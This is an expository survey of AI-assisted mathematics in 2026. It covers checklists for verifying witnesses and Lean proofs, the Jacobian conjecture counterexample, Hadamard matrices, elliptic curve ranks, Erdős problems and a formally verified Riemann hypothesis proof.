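A 0 means that the judge could stay under the limit only by passing everything. The tests used deliberately weak models, so current ones should do better. Still, the best method failed to catch more than a third of the wrong research proofs.

An AI review that finds no errors in a proof is weak evidence that the proof is correct. Liu and two colleagues had a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture in number theory, and twelve rounds of checks by Claude and GPT models found nothing wrong with it. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places. In another manuscript, OSVerify found a serious error, and GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof. Three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found a second error that broke the proof again.

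### A checklist by type of result

| Result | What to do | What this rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness | Recalculate the property from the printed object, in exact arithmetic and without the code that found it. | Any fault in the search, including a language model's mistake. | Whether the object answers the intended question, and whether smaller ones exist. |
| Case list | Read the proof that the list is complete. Run an independent program on another kind of processor and compare the counts at every stage. Hide a known solution in the search and see whether the program finds it. | Random hardware errors and most programming errors. | A mistake in the completeness proof, or an assumption common to both programs. |
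| SAT certificate | Run a verified checker on it. Write the formula again with a separate program, and test the translation on a case with a known solution. | Faults in the solver or its compiler. | The argument that the theorem follows if the formula has no solution. |
| Numerical bound | Repeat the calculation with interval arithmetic from a different library, and confirm that the whole interval lies on the right side of the inequality. | Rounding errors and most library faults. | The reduction of the theorem to the inequality. |
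| Formal proof | Compare the statement with the intended one and recheck the proof with more than one kernel. | Gaps in the reasoning and missing cases. | A bug or a misreading that everyone missed, and any errors in the accompanying paper. |
| Proof in prose | Ask specialists to read it, and run a verification agent first to save them time. | The errors they find. | The errors they miss. |

Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, writes that with a Lean certificate people need only check the translation, with the July kernel bug as a caveat. For a large proof from an unknown source, or from a language model, that caveat adds some work. Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, lists the usual tests: the project compiles, it uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and it passes a program called lean4checker. Those tests do not reveal a wrong statement, and they may not reveal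 an exploited bug. A more careful check has five steps:

1. Read the statement and every definition it uses that does not come from Mathlib. In the Zulip Chat Archive, Rute recommends a separate file for each well-known problem that contains the statement and imports nothing but Mathlib, so that there is little to read.
2. Compile the project with a current version of Lean and list the axioms. An extra axiom may simply assume the theorem.
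3. Run Comparator, a program that checks whether the proof establishes exactly the statement in the trusted file. It also keeps code in the proof from tampering with the kernel, so Hulin's bug does not affect it. The Collatz bug does, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns.
4. Run a current version of an independent checker such as nanoda. Independence matters here. Another checker, lean4lean, had the Collatz bug too, because its authors had copied the relevant part of Lean's kernel.
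5. Ask a specialist to read the written paper before relying on any of its lemmas, since the first four steps test only the Lean proof.

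## Counterexamples and constructions found with language models

Several of the best-known results from language models in 2026 are explicit counterexamples, which are easy to compare with the objects that older searches found or failed to find. The one that attracted the most attention refuted the Jacobian conjecture. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted it on the social network X on 19 July 2026, after working with the company's model Claude Fable 5.

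### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only polynomials. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has an inverse, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y). Other maps have no inverse because they send two different points to the same point.

Calculus gives a local test for whether a smooth map has an inverse. Near any point the map is approximately linear, and its Jacobian determinant, a number computed from the partial derivatives, is the factor by which it multiplies small volumes there. If the determinant is not zero, the map has an inverse close to that point, but it may not have one overall. For example, squaring on the non-zero complex numbers has a local inverse everywhere, yet 3 and −3 have the same square.

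Ott-Heinrich Keller, who also made the conjecture about tilings with cubes, posed the Jacobian conjecture in 1939. It states that if the Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map on the complex numbers is the same non-zero number at every point, then the map has an inverse that also consists of polynomials. This is easy to prove for one variable, since the graph of a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) lists other results known before 2026. Wang had proved the conjecture for maps of degree at most 2 in any number of variables, and Moh had proved it for maps in two variables up to degree 100. Pinchuk had found a polynomial map of the real plane whose determinant varies but is never zero, and which has no inverse because it sends different points to the same place.

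Alpöge's map sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Three different points all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second and third points xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, which keeps the arithmetic short:

| Point | F₁ | F₂ | F₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
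| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

So the map has no inverse. Computing the determinant takes longer by hand, though a computer algebra program does it at once. Close to the origin the map is almost (z, y, 2x), which has determinant −2. Surprisingly, the determinant is −2 everywhere else too. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed both facts in Isabelle within a day (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). They also extended the result to every number of variables above three by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The case of two variables is still open, and according to Liu it is the one experts mostly care about.

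### How large a search?

Terence Tao estimated the odds against such a map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. The largest degree in the map is seven, so each partial derivative has degree at most six and the determinant has degree at most 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all but the constant one must vanish, which gives 1,329 equations. (Tao's post gives 1,299, an arithmetic slip.) Three polynomials of degree seven in three variables have 120 coefficients each, or 360 in total. Tao concludes that brute force was very unlikely to find the map. This is surely right for a blind search, since trying only −1, 0 and 1 for each coefficient would already mean more than 10¹⁷¹ maps.

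The count is weaker evidence than it may seem, however. It would also suggest that, apart from flukes, no map of degree seven has a constant determinant, yet (x + y⁷, y, z) has one. It also assumes a search without any structure, whereas Alpöge's map has a good deal of structure. For any nonzero number t, multiplying x by t, dividing y by t and dividing z by t² divides F₁ by t², divides F₂ by t and multiplies F₃ by t. Taking t = −1 turns the second point in the table into the third. Restricting a search to maps with this symmetry leaves 26 of the 360 coefficients. The determinant can then contain only products of xy and x²z, which reduces the number of equations from 1,329 to 36.

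Twenty-six coefficients are still too many to try value by value. With whole numbers from −12 to 12, which is the range the expanded map needs, there would be about 2 × 10³⁶ combinations. But nobody has to guess the values if the equations can supply them. Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, shows how far this goes in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), making the simplest choice at each stage:

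1. Choose the third polynomial. If a map has a polynomial inverse, none of its polynomials can be a product of two others. A map whose third polynomial is x + x²y + x³z = x(1 + xy + x²z) therefore cannot have one, and it is enough to make its determinant constant.
2. Let the other two polynomials be a + bz and c + dz, where a, b, c and d involve only x and y. The determinant then has a part with z², a part with z and a part without z. The first two must vanish.
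3. The part with z² vanishes if b = u³ and d = xu², for any polynomial u. The part with z then suggests u = 1 + λxy, a = y²p and c = yq, where λ is a number and p and q are quadratics in u.
4. Six numbers remain, and the equations determine them. One is λ = −2/3.

The result is Alpöge's map, apart from a rescaling of the coordinates. So someone could have found it by hand in 1939. But van den Essen had a good hint, because he modelled the third polynomial on the one in Alpöge's map. The search looks smaller in hindsight than it was, as does Lander and Parkin's.

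### Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic

Tao also explains why such a map exists. The product of a linear polynomial L = as + bt and a quadratic Q = cs² + dst + et² is a cubic in s and t. A typical cubic comes from more than one such pair, because it has three linear factors and any of them can serve as L.

Locally the ambiguity disappears, as long as L and Q have no common factor. A small change in the cubic moves its three factors only slightly, so someone who knew which of them was L can still pick it out. One other freedom remains, because doubling L and halving Q leaves the product unchanged. A single condition deals with both problems:

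a²e − abd + b²c = 1.

The left side is zero exactly when L and Q share a factor, and it doubles when L doubles and Q halves. Among the pairs that meet this condition, multiplication has an inverse near every pair, but a typical cubic comes from three different pairs.

This almost refutes the conjecture, but the map has to go from three free numbers to three numbers, and a pair has five coefficients with one condition on them, which leaves four dimensions. Tao keeps only the cubics in which s²t has coefficient 1, which adds the condition ad + bc = 1. He then had to describe all the solutions of the two conditions by polynomials in three free numbers. If a is not zero, then a, b and c determine d and e. If a is zero, the conditions become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, so b and c are both 1, while d and e can be anything. Either way, two free numbers remain for each value of a, and Tao found polynomials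 that cover all the cases at once. They give Alpöge's map after trivial changes of variable.

The three points in the table now have a simple meaning. Their common image stands for the cubic

s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2),

and each point corresponds to choosing a different factor as L.

Tao called the step at a = 0 a miracle and had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. Van Dobben de Bruyn (2026) later gave one in *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*, with a theorem that determines exactly which choices of slice work. Andy Jiang had posted a geometric account, also found with AI, a day after the announcement. On the same day Gallagher published a family of maps in which a typical point can have any number of preimages from three upwards, and Gao then built examples in four and five variables that do not come from the three-variable ones. The original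 result was given as one line of symbols, and people did most of the work of explaining and extending it.

### What is known about how the model found it

Very little is public about how Alpöge found the example. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Van den Essen writes that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found it.

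In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, the hobbyist SonOfLilit (2026) tried to reconstruct how the map was found. SonOfLilit gave one copy of Fable the map and had it write directions that did not reveal the answer. A second copy followed the directions, and SonOfLilit added or removed hints until it succeeded. The hints that worked were to use three variables, to look for a map that is three-to-one, and to combine two simpler maps whose determinants cancel. This shows that the model can succeed when given a few ideas about structure, but not who had those ideas in July.

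The map may also have had a forerunner. In *On disproving and resurrecting the Jacobian conjecture (1939)*, a discussion that van Tol started in 2026, one participant passes on a claim that a Russian paper of 1999 has a similar map in two variables, with determinant −2 but with a division by y. On a different forum, j2kun attributes the earlier map to Vitushkin and quotes a statement from a conversation with Claude that it was "almost certainly" the starting point. That statement is not evidence of what happened in another conversation. Without the original exchange, outsiders cannot tell whether the model worked the map out, adapted a published example or followed a mathematician's suggestion.

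### Two older records

A Hadamard matrix is a square table of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns. This one has order 4:

```
+ + + +
+ + - -
+ - + -
+ - - +
```

The order of a Hadamard matrix must be 1, 2 or a multiple of 4, and the Hadamard conjecture is that every multiple of 4 occurs. General constructions cover most orders. Raymond Paley's 1933 construction gives a matrix of order q + 1 for every prime q that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, which covers orders 4, 8, 12, 20 and 24. It does not give one of order 668, because 667 = 23 × 29 is not prime.

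People search for tables of such orders. A table of order 668 has 446,224 entries, but by a standard reduction it is enough to find four circular sequences of 167 signs, which still leaves about 10²⁰¹ candidates. For every shift from 1 to 83 places, the four sequences taken together must agree with their shifted copies in exactly half of the positions. The number of shifts that fail is an obvious score for a guided search, but as is usual with such scores, a candidate with few failures may be far from any solution.

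Hadi Kharaghani and Behruz Tayfeh-Rezaie found a Hadamard matrix of order 428 by computer in 2005, which left 668 as the smallest order for which none was known. Liu reports that on 12 August 2026 Alpöge, Voinov and Reynolds-Haertle, assisted by Claude, announced matrices of all twelve unresolved orders below 2000. Anyone can check the matrix of order 668 by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows, about 150 million comparisons of signs, which takes a computer a moment. Finding matrices of twelve orders at once suggests a general method rather than a lucky run. Other mathematicians have since analysed the structure of the matrices. Liu does not say how much of the method came from Claude and how much from the three people.

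The division is clearer for the ranks of elliptic curves. A curve's rank is the number of independent solutions it has in fractions, and nobody knows whether there is a largest possible rank. In 2006, Noam Elkies pioneered the method behind the recent records and found a curve of rank at least 28. The method starts with a family of curves, one for each value of a parameter, that all have many independent solutions, and searches for members with more. Counting each curve's solutions modulo many primes, as Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer did, shows which members are worth examining more closely.

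The record rose to 29 in 2024. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026, in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, that AI-assisted searches had raised it to at least 32 since August. A list of 32 solutions is a witness, because one can put each into the equation and then compute a determinant that is non-zero only if they are independent. The list doesn't show whether a 33rd independent solution exists. Three steps in about three months is much faster than the previous one step in eighteen years, but of the four tests, the record does clearly well only on the one for checking. The searches still used Elkies's technique, and whether ranks have a limit is as unclear as before.

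### Constructions that need a proof

A matrix or a list of solutions fits in a file, but three other constructions from 2026 involve something infinite, so no finite calculation would confirm them.

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1, which makes about 2n pairs. A grid with spacing 1/√65 gives about 8n pairs, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² and so each point away from the edge has 16 neighbours at distance 1. Numbers with more representations as a sum of two squares give still more pairs, but the number of pairs per point grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed c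 > 0, there are arrangements with more than n^(1+c) pairs for infinitely many n.

The conjecture concerns what happens as n grows, so a drawing of one arrangement cannot disprove it. The grid comes from the complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers, and the model replaced these with richer number systems. It relied on a 1960s theorem by Golod and Shafarevich that certain towers of ever larger number systems never end. Liu reports that nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument, and that Anthropic announced a slightly weaker disproof by Claude Mythos days later.

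Kevin Buzzard describes the formal check in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), on the blog Xena. Within a week, a system from the company Logical Intelligence had formalized the step from the theorem to the construction, but it assumed the theorem itself, whose proof runs to more than 100 pages. On 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete formalization. The model Sol had written 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, about half as much as Mathlib accumulated in nine years.

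The second construction is a group that is not sofic. A group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can imitate any finite part of its multiplication table with errors at an arbitrarily small fraction of the points. The integers under addition are sofic because rotating a circle of N points by k places imitates adding k, and a large enough N keeps any finite collection of integers distinct. Whether every group is sofic had been open for over twenty years. A proof that a group is not sofic must rule out good imitations on finite sets of every size. OpenAI announced such a group on 1 August, among ten results from an internal version of its model Astra, all with Lean certificates. Willison (2026) relays the company's statement that none of the ten problems had seen progress on its main result for at least a decade, and that each cost less than $2,000 in computing at an earlier model's prices.

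The third is an operator on Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional space in which lengths and angles behave as in ordinary geometry. A linear operator on a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates always maps some line through the origin into itself. In infinite dimensions, an operator may preserve no line. The shift, which turns (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) into (0, x₁, x₂, …), preserves none, though it does preserve the subspace of sequences that begin with 0. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded operator on Hilbert space preserves some closed subspace other than zero and the whole space. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators that preserve no such subspace, but on other infinite-dimensional spaces.

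*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that Anthropic settled the question for Hilbert space on 2 December. The five-page paper names Claude as its author and constructs an operator with no non-trivial closed invariant subspace. Proving this requires showing that, for every non-zero vector v, linear combinations of v and its successive images under the operator come arbitrarily close to every point of the space. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

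### Which kinds of search suit a machine

In August, Timothy Gowers noticed that language models had solved nearly all of their most famous problems by finding counterexamples. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), he asks why, but first finds the pattern hard to state. "There is a number N such that every odd number above N is a sum of three primes" begins with "there is", so logically N refutes a universal statement. Yet everyone regards this result, which Vinogradov proved, as a theorem, because nearly all the work is in finding the three primes rather than N. Mathematicians also tend to say "counterexample" only when they had reason to believe the refuted statement. Few experts firmly believed that all groups were sofic, so Gowers considers the new non-sofic group an example of something people half expected.

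The logical form of a problem therefore explains little. Gowers looks instead at how people find examples, and lists eight methods:

| Method | How it works | Does it suit a fast, well-read machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | Try the standard examples one after another. | Yes |
| Standard constructions | Combine known examples through products, quotients or limits. | Gowers leaves this open. |
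| Choose later | Start proving that an unspecified object works, and let each step settle more of what it must be. | Less clearly |
| Prove the opposite | Attempt to show that no example exists, and see which lemma would be needed. An object that breaks the lemma may be the example. | Less clearly |
| Successive approximation | Make a guess, work out why it fails, and guess again. | Less clearly |
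| Just do it | Build an infinite object in stages, each satisfying one more condition. | Yes |
| Random | Show that an object picked at random has a good chance of working. | Yes, unless the probabilities need new ideas |
| Generic | Show that the objects that fail form a negligible set. | Yes |

As described earlier, contributors to the Equational Theories Project built infinite tables entry by entry, and Wagner's near miss with 30 vertices became a counterexample through successive approximation.

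The three methods in the middle depend on judging whether an approach is getting anywhere. Gowers calls this judgment a "nose", and thinks people may keep an advantage where a search branches so much that only ruthless pruning makes it feasible. Part of the evidence is Gowers's own experience of discussing open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro. The model often ended by reducing the question to a narrower one, which sounds promising, but less so after five such reductions without visible progress. Gowers also points out that models learn from finished proofs, which omit the dead ends, but that a system able to try many things has less need to prune.

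The Jacobian counterexample fits this scheme less well than it appears to. Van den Essen's derivation is a clear example of choosing later, since it leaves the polynomial u unspecified until the equations determine its form. If Fable found the map in a similar way, it has a better sense of which approaches are promising than Gowers suspected, but if it tried many structured guesses until one worked, Gowers is right. The conversation that would settle this has not been published.

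Another detail in van den Essen's paper supports Gowers's view. The simplest possible starting polynomial in two variables is x + x²y. Even after seeing Alpöge's map, van den Essen assumed that extending this polynomial to a counterexample in three variables was too much to hope for, and only later saw that a small change of coordinates does it. An expert's sense of what is unlikely usually saves time, but here it misled him. A model with the resources to try unpromising approaches loses little by doing so.

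Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University, said that finding such a map is "exactly the kind of thing I would expect" of AI, in remarks repeated in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* adds his reason, that there are a lot of polynomials and people cannot easily check them all. That explains why people missed the map but not how a model found it, because no computer can check 10¹⁷¹ candidates either. Something had to narrow the field first, whether it was the model's reading, a hint from Mathew or Alpöge, or luck. Blumberg is more convincing when he says that one counterexample is a smaller achievement than a proof of the conjecture would have been. Gowers's pattern has weakened since August, with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

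Buzzard describes a smaller case that drew the same kind of reaction. In an ordinary group with n elements, combining any element with itself n times gives the identity. About sixty years ago, Alexander Grothendieck asked whether this also holds for finite group schemes, which are families of groups defined by equations. On 11 July Buzzard received a 12-page counterexample that Sol had found, a group scheme of order 4 in which combining an element with itself four times does not always give the identity. Buzzard declined to read it and asked for a formal version. Four hours later Fable had written a formal version of 1,076 lines, which Buzzard checked on a laptop in less than five minutes.

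Buzzard had once spent a week working hard on the problem. Over lunch at Imperial College, a colleague argued that such an easy counterexample only showed that people had not thought enough about the problem, so it could not have been very interesting.

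## Proofs found with language models

Anyone can confirm Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with some arithmetic. A proof that something holds in every case is harder to trust, because a single wrong step invalidates it, and language models write wrong steps as fluently as correct ones. Systems that use language models to find proofs therefore pair the model with a checker.

### The propose-and-check loop

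The systems differ in detail, but most repeat these steps:

1. The model reads the problem, often looks up related papers, and writes a plan, usually a list of lemmas that together would give the theorem.
2. It writes and runs programs that test the lemmas on small cases, and drops or changes the ones that fail.
3. It drafts proofs of the remaining lemmas.
4. A checker goes through the draft. This is either a second language model that acts as a critic or a proof assistant such as Lean.
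5. The model receives the list of errors and revises the draft, or the whole plan if the errors go too deep. The loop ends when the checker finds nothing wrong or the budget runs out.

Aarhus University calls a system formal if a compiler checks its proofs, and informal if it writes prose that experts still have to check. Liu helped to build several informal systems. Rethlas uses one agent to generate proofs and another to verify them. GPT-5.5 Pro by itself gave a wrong proof of a statement about algebraic groups, but Rethlas, running on GPT-5.5, found a correct one in 44 minutes. Danus adds more agents, which share a growing graph of verified facts. It solved a combinatorics problem in about five days, after GPT-5.5 Pro had found no solution. Liu selected these cases, so they show that combining generation and verification can help, but not how often it does.

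| Stage | Closest older tool | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and lemmas | None. People such as Winker, or Appel and Haken, did this. | The model writes a strategy in ordinary language. |
| Experiments | Search programs and SAT solvers | The model writes the program or the formula. |
| Draft | Provers such as EQP | The model takes large steps and cites known theorems. |
| Check by a proof assistant | The same proof assistants | Nothing, except that far more text passes through them. |
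| Check by a critic | Human referees | A program reads the prose, and it misses some errors. |
| Revision | Clause learning in SAT solvers | An error can change the strategy as well as rule out a case. |

No older program carried out the first stage. Graffiti produced conjectures, but only of one fixed form. EQP derived thousands of intermediate formulas but did not use any of them as goals, and Winker's lemmas came from a person. *Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026) describes a workflow that sets its own intermediate goals and revises them when they fail. On one Erdős problem, about adding and subtracting arrows, the new proof began with the realization that the proposed route counted the wrong objects. A prover cannot reach such a conclusion because it does not plan a route.

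### A pattern in nine graphs

In the study of Ramsey graphs by Przybocki and colleagues, people carried out the loop by hand, using a different program at almost every stage. They looked at graphs in which no four vertices are all joined to one another and no t vertices are all unjoined. Such a graph is doubly saturated if adding any missing edge creates four vertices that are all joined, and removing any edge creates t vertices that are all unjoined. The definition also works with other numbers in place of four, and the simplest example is a cycle of five vertices, where both numbers are three. In 1982 Charles Grinstead and Sam Roberts knew of three more examples and asked whether there were others. The question then received little attention.

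Przybocki and colleagues proved that there are infinitely many. For every t from 4 upwards, there is a doubly saturated graph on 6t − 11 vertices. They got there in six steps:

1. For t = 4 a complete list of graphs was available, and it contains six doubly saturated ones. The smallest consists of 13 points on a circle, joined whenever they are 1, 3 or 4 places apart.
2. For t = 5 there are far too many graphs to list, so they used a SAT solver. It showed that no example has 18 or fewer vertices, but for 19 it had not finished after a day. They guessed that a solution would again have circular symmetry and found one with distances 4, 5, 6 and 8.
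3. For larger t the formulas became unwieldy. ChatGPT-5.1 Pro wrote a search program of its own, which found circular examples for every t from 6 to 12.
4. They asked ChatGPT for a rule that fits all nine cases. It soon noticed that the number of vertices was always 6t − 11. The distances were harder, because different sets of distances can describe the same graph. After some steering, it rewrote each set in a standard form and found a rule, which it could not prove.
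5. ChatGPT-5.4 Pro later found a proof and a simpler form of the rule. With m = t − 2, take 6m + 1 points on a circle and join those that are m places apart, or any number of places from 2m + 1 to 3m.
6. Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote the proof out in detail, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, turned it into more than 1,000 lines of Lean on the second attempt.

For t = 4 the rule gives distances 2, 5 and 6. This is the 13-point graph from the list with its points relabelled. Doubling its distances 1, 3 and 4 gives 2, 6 and 8, and on a circle of 13 points, going 8 places one way reaches the same point as going 5 places the other way.

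One part of the proof shows that no four points are all joined to one another. Suppose four points were. The four gaps between them around the circle add up to 6m + 1, and each gap is either m or at least 2m + 1. If two gaps were at least 2m + 1, the total would be at least 2m + 2(2m + 1) = 6m + 2, which is too much. So at least three gaps equal m, and two of those are next to each other. The points at their outer ends are 2m places apart, but the rule does not join points at that distance.

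The researchers chose the question, guessed the symmetry and told ChatGPT which of its approaches looked promising. They steered it away from the eigenvalues of the graphs and towards the arithmetic of the distances. ChatGPT found the rule and the proof. In the FunSearch work on cap sets, people instead spotted the symmetry afterwards, in what the program had found. The result is still modest. A language model also proved that a doubly saturated graph of this kind needs at least 2t + 1 vertices. For t = 5 this bound is 11, but the SAT solver had already shown that the true minimum is 19.

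### Erdős problems, and some that were not open

Thomas Bloom's website collects more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that the site then labeled 685 of its 1,105 problems "open", which means only that it listed no solution. Using GPT-5, they found in the literature solutions to ten of these problems and partial progress on ten others.

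Some problems labeled open have forgotten solutions, which complicates any count of what AI has solved. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write solutions to problems with that label in ordinary prose, then gave the promising ones to experts. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, described in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), worked in Lean instead. The First Proof project avoids the problem of forgotten solutions by posing lemmas that its organizers have proved in their own research but never published.

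| Project (all 2026) | Problems attempted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 700 with the label "open" | 13 settled: 5 by apparently new proofs, 8 by finding old ones |
| First Proof, round one | 10 unpublished lemmas | About 5 proved by OpenAI's model, 6 by Google DeepMind's |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 353 with a statement in Lean | 9 solved |
| First Proof, round two | 10 unpublished lemmas | 7 with a passing grade for at least one of four systems |

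Jiang and colleagues warn that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate, because it mixes new proofs with solutions found in the literature and because nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. Nine out of 353, or 2.5%, is a cleaner figure. It is much lower than the rates for First Proof, but First Proof's lemmas were known to have short proofs, while an Erdős problem may be false, extremely hard, or both.

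The reported cost of AlphaProof Nexus is a few hundred dollars per problem, counting only the attempts that succeeded. If each of its 344 failures also cost $300, the nine solutions cost nearly $12,000 each. *h1* (2026), which reran some of the problems with a different system, also counts only successful attempts. An attempt that works one time in ten will succeed at least once in 16 tries about 81% of the time, so a success after many tries is weak evidence that the first try was likely to work. Repeated attempts can also all fail, as they did on Problem 125, where Lean ran out of time in all 16 of *h1*'s attempts.

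The full version of AlphaProof Nexus coordinates many agents and can call on AlphaProof, an older system trained to prove olympiad-level theorems. It found solutions to nine open Erdős problems, but a basic agent that only alternates between a language model and the Lean compiler also found all nine, according to *DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus Solves 9 Open Erdős Problems Using Formal Verification* (2026). Two of the problems had been open for 56 years. However, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that Problem 12 was settled only in part and Problem 138 only in a variant. It adds that many of the Erdős problems solved with AI were obscure, though exceptions include Problem 90, the unit distance conjecture.

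Liu calls the first batch, from January, low-hanging fruit. Problem 397 turned out to be a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Erdős had worded Problem 728 vaguely, so somebody had to choose an exact reading for a formal proof. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle together had produced a Lean proof by 6 January. A forum participant called KoishiChan, who had found earlier solutions to several other problems supposedly solved by AI, then searched the literature and found none for this one. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the problem as the first Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution known.

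Surveys also apply the label "open problem" loosely. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) reviewed papers that made substantial use of AI and counted 717 named open problems, of which 103 were still open and 93 partly solved. The oldest entry on its list of full solutions is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Srinivasa Ramanujan conjectured in 1913 and Trygve Nagell proved in 1948. Another 36 of the problems date from 2026, so mathematicians had had little time to work on them.

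### The Riemann hypothesis

That is not true of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. An earlier section stated it in terms of the zeros of the zeta function, but it can also be stated in terms of primes. Suppose each power of a prime p up to X contributes ln p to a sum. For X = 10, the powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the sum is 7.83. For X = 100, it is 94.05. The sum always stays fairly close to X, and the Riemann hypothesis is the claim that the gap grows essentially no faster than √X.

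Claude had tried the problem earlier in 2026 and failed. Anthropic reported that the attempt unintentionally produced a new partial result about the zeros.

The successful attempt builds on Stepanov's proof of an analogous statement about the number of solutions an equation has in remainders on division by a prime. The proof constructs a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, so there can be at most D solutions. If every solution is a zero of multiplicity M, just as 1 is a double zero of (x − 1)², each solution counts as M of the D zeros, and the bound improves to D/M. Multiplicity depends on derivatives, however, and there is no known way to differentiate a whole number.

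Alpöge (2026) explains the division of work in a four-page note released with the proof. Alpöge had a simplified setting in which two different ideas worked together, and steered Claude towards the corresponding full-scale setting. There they replaced multiplicity with theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift serves as one more order of vanishing. Claude proposed chaining together about √X lifts for the sum up to X, which means about 1,000 for the primes up to a million and longer chains for larger X. Alpöge expects this one-line proposal to astonish other mathematicians.

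From there on, Claude did more and more of the mathematics. Alpöge admits having little mastery of automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, the field the proof ended up in, and writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the note's timeline of about six weeks begins with a Stepanov-style determinant that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with the generalized hypothesis on 16 November.

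This account comes from Alpöge, who worked with Claude and is employed by the company that makes it. Claude compiled the timeline, and Alpöge warns that some of its entries paraphrase a machine-written summary and might make no sense. Without the conversations, outsiders cannot tell how many of the turning points came from Alpöge. Still, the admission about automorphic forms makes the account somewhat more credible, because people seldom invent unflattering details about themselves.

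A written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the Lean proof, which has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. The day after, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it against four criteria that Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the release:

- The statement is right. It is the version in Mathlib, which experts had vetted long before.
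- The library compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
- The library proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem with a short file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib.
- The proof exploits no fault in a kernel. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

The Lean and Mathlib communities point out that, for two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, a formal proof based on set theory shows that neither would accept a false theorem. That answers much of the worry left by the summer's kernel bugs. People also ran the checks on an export containing no executable code, so nothing hidden in the Lean files could interfere with them.

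Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, separately checked the proof. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that every file compiled, that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, and that the independent checker nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 declarations on which they depend. A 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written in ordinary prose, appeared on the same day as Alpöge's, but within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

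On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable version of 300,000. The shorter version has less than half a per cent of the original's lines and is smaller than the Isabelle version of Munkres's topology textbook. Rubinstein's team ran six kernels on it, and all accepted it. Most of the original 17 million lines were therefore unnecessary, at least when building on Mathlib. Alpöge had predicted this, warning that the argument might contain many strange choices.

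### Did the older programs only compute faster?

Liu considers the older programs brute force, as the first section explained, because they proposed no ideas and a person with enough time could have done the same work. Liu finds traces of brute force even in the later programs that had a learned guide, partly because a program checked every candidate automatically.

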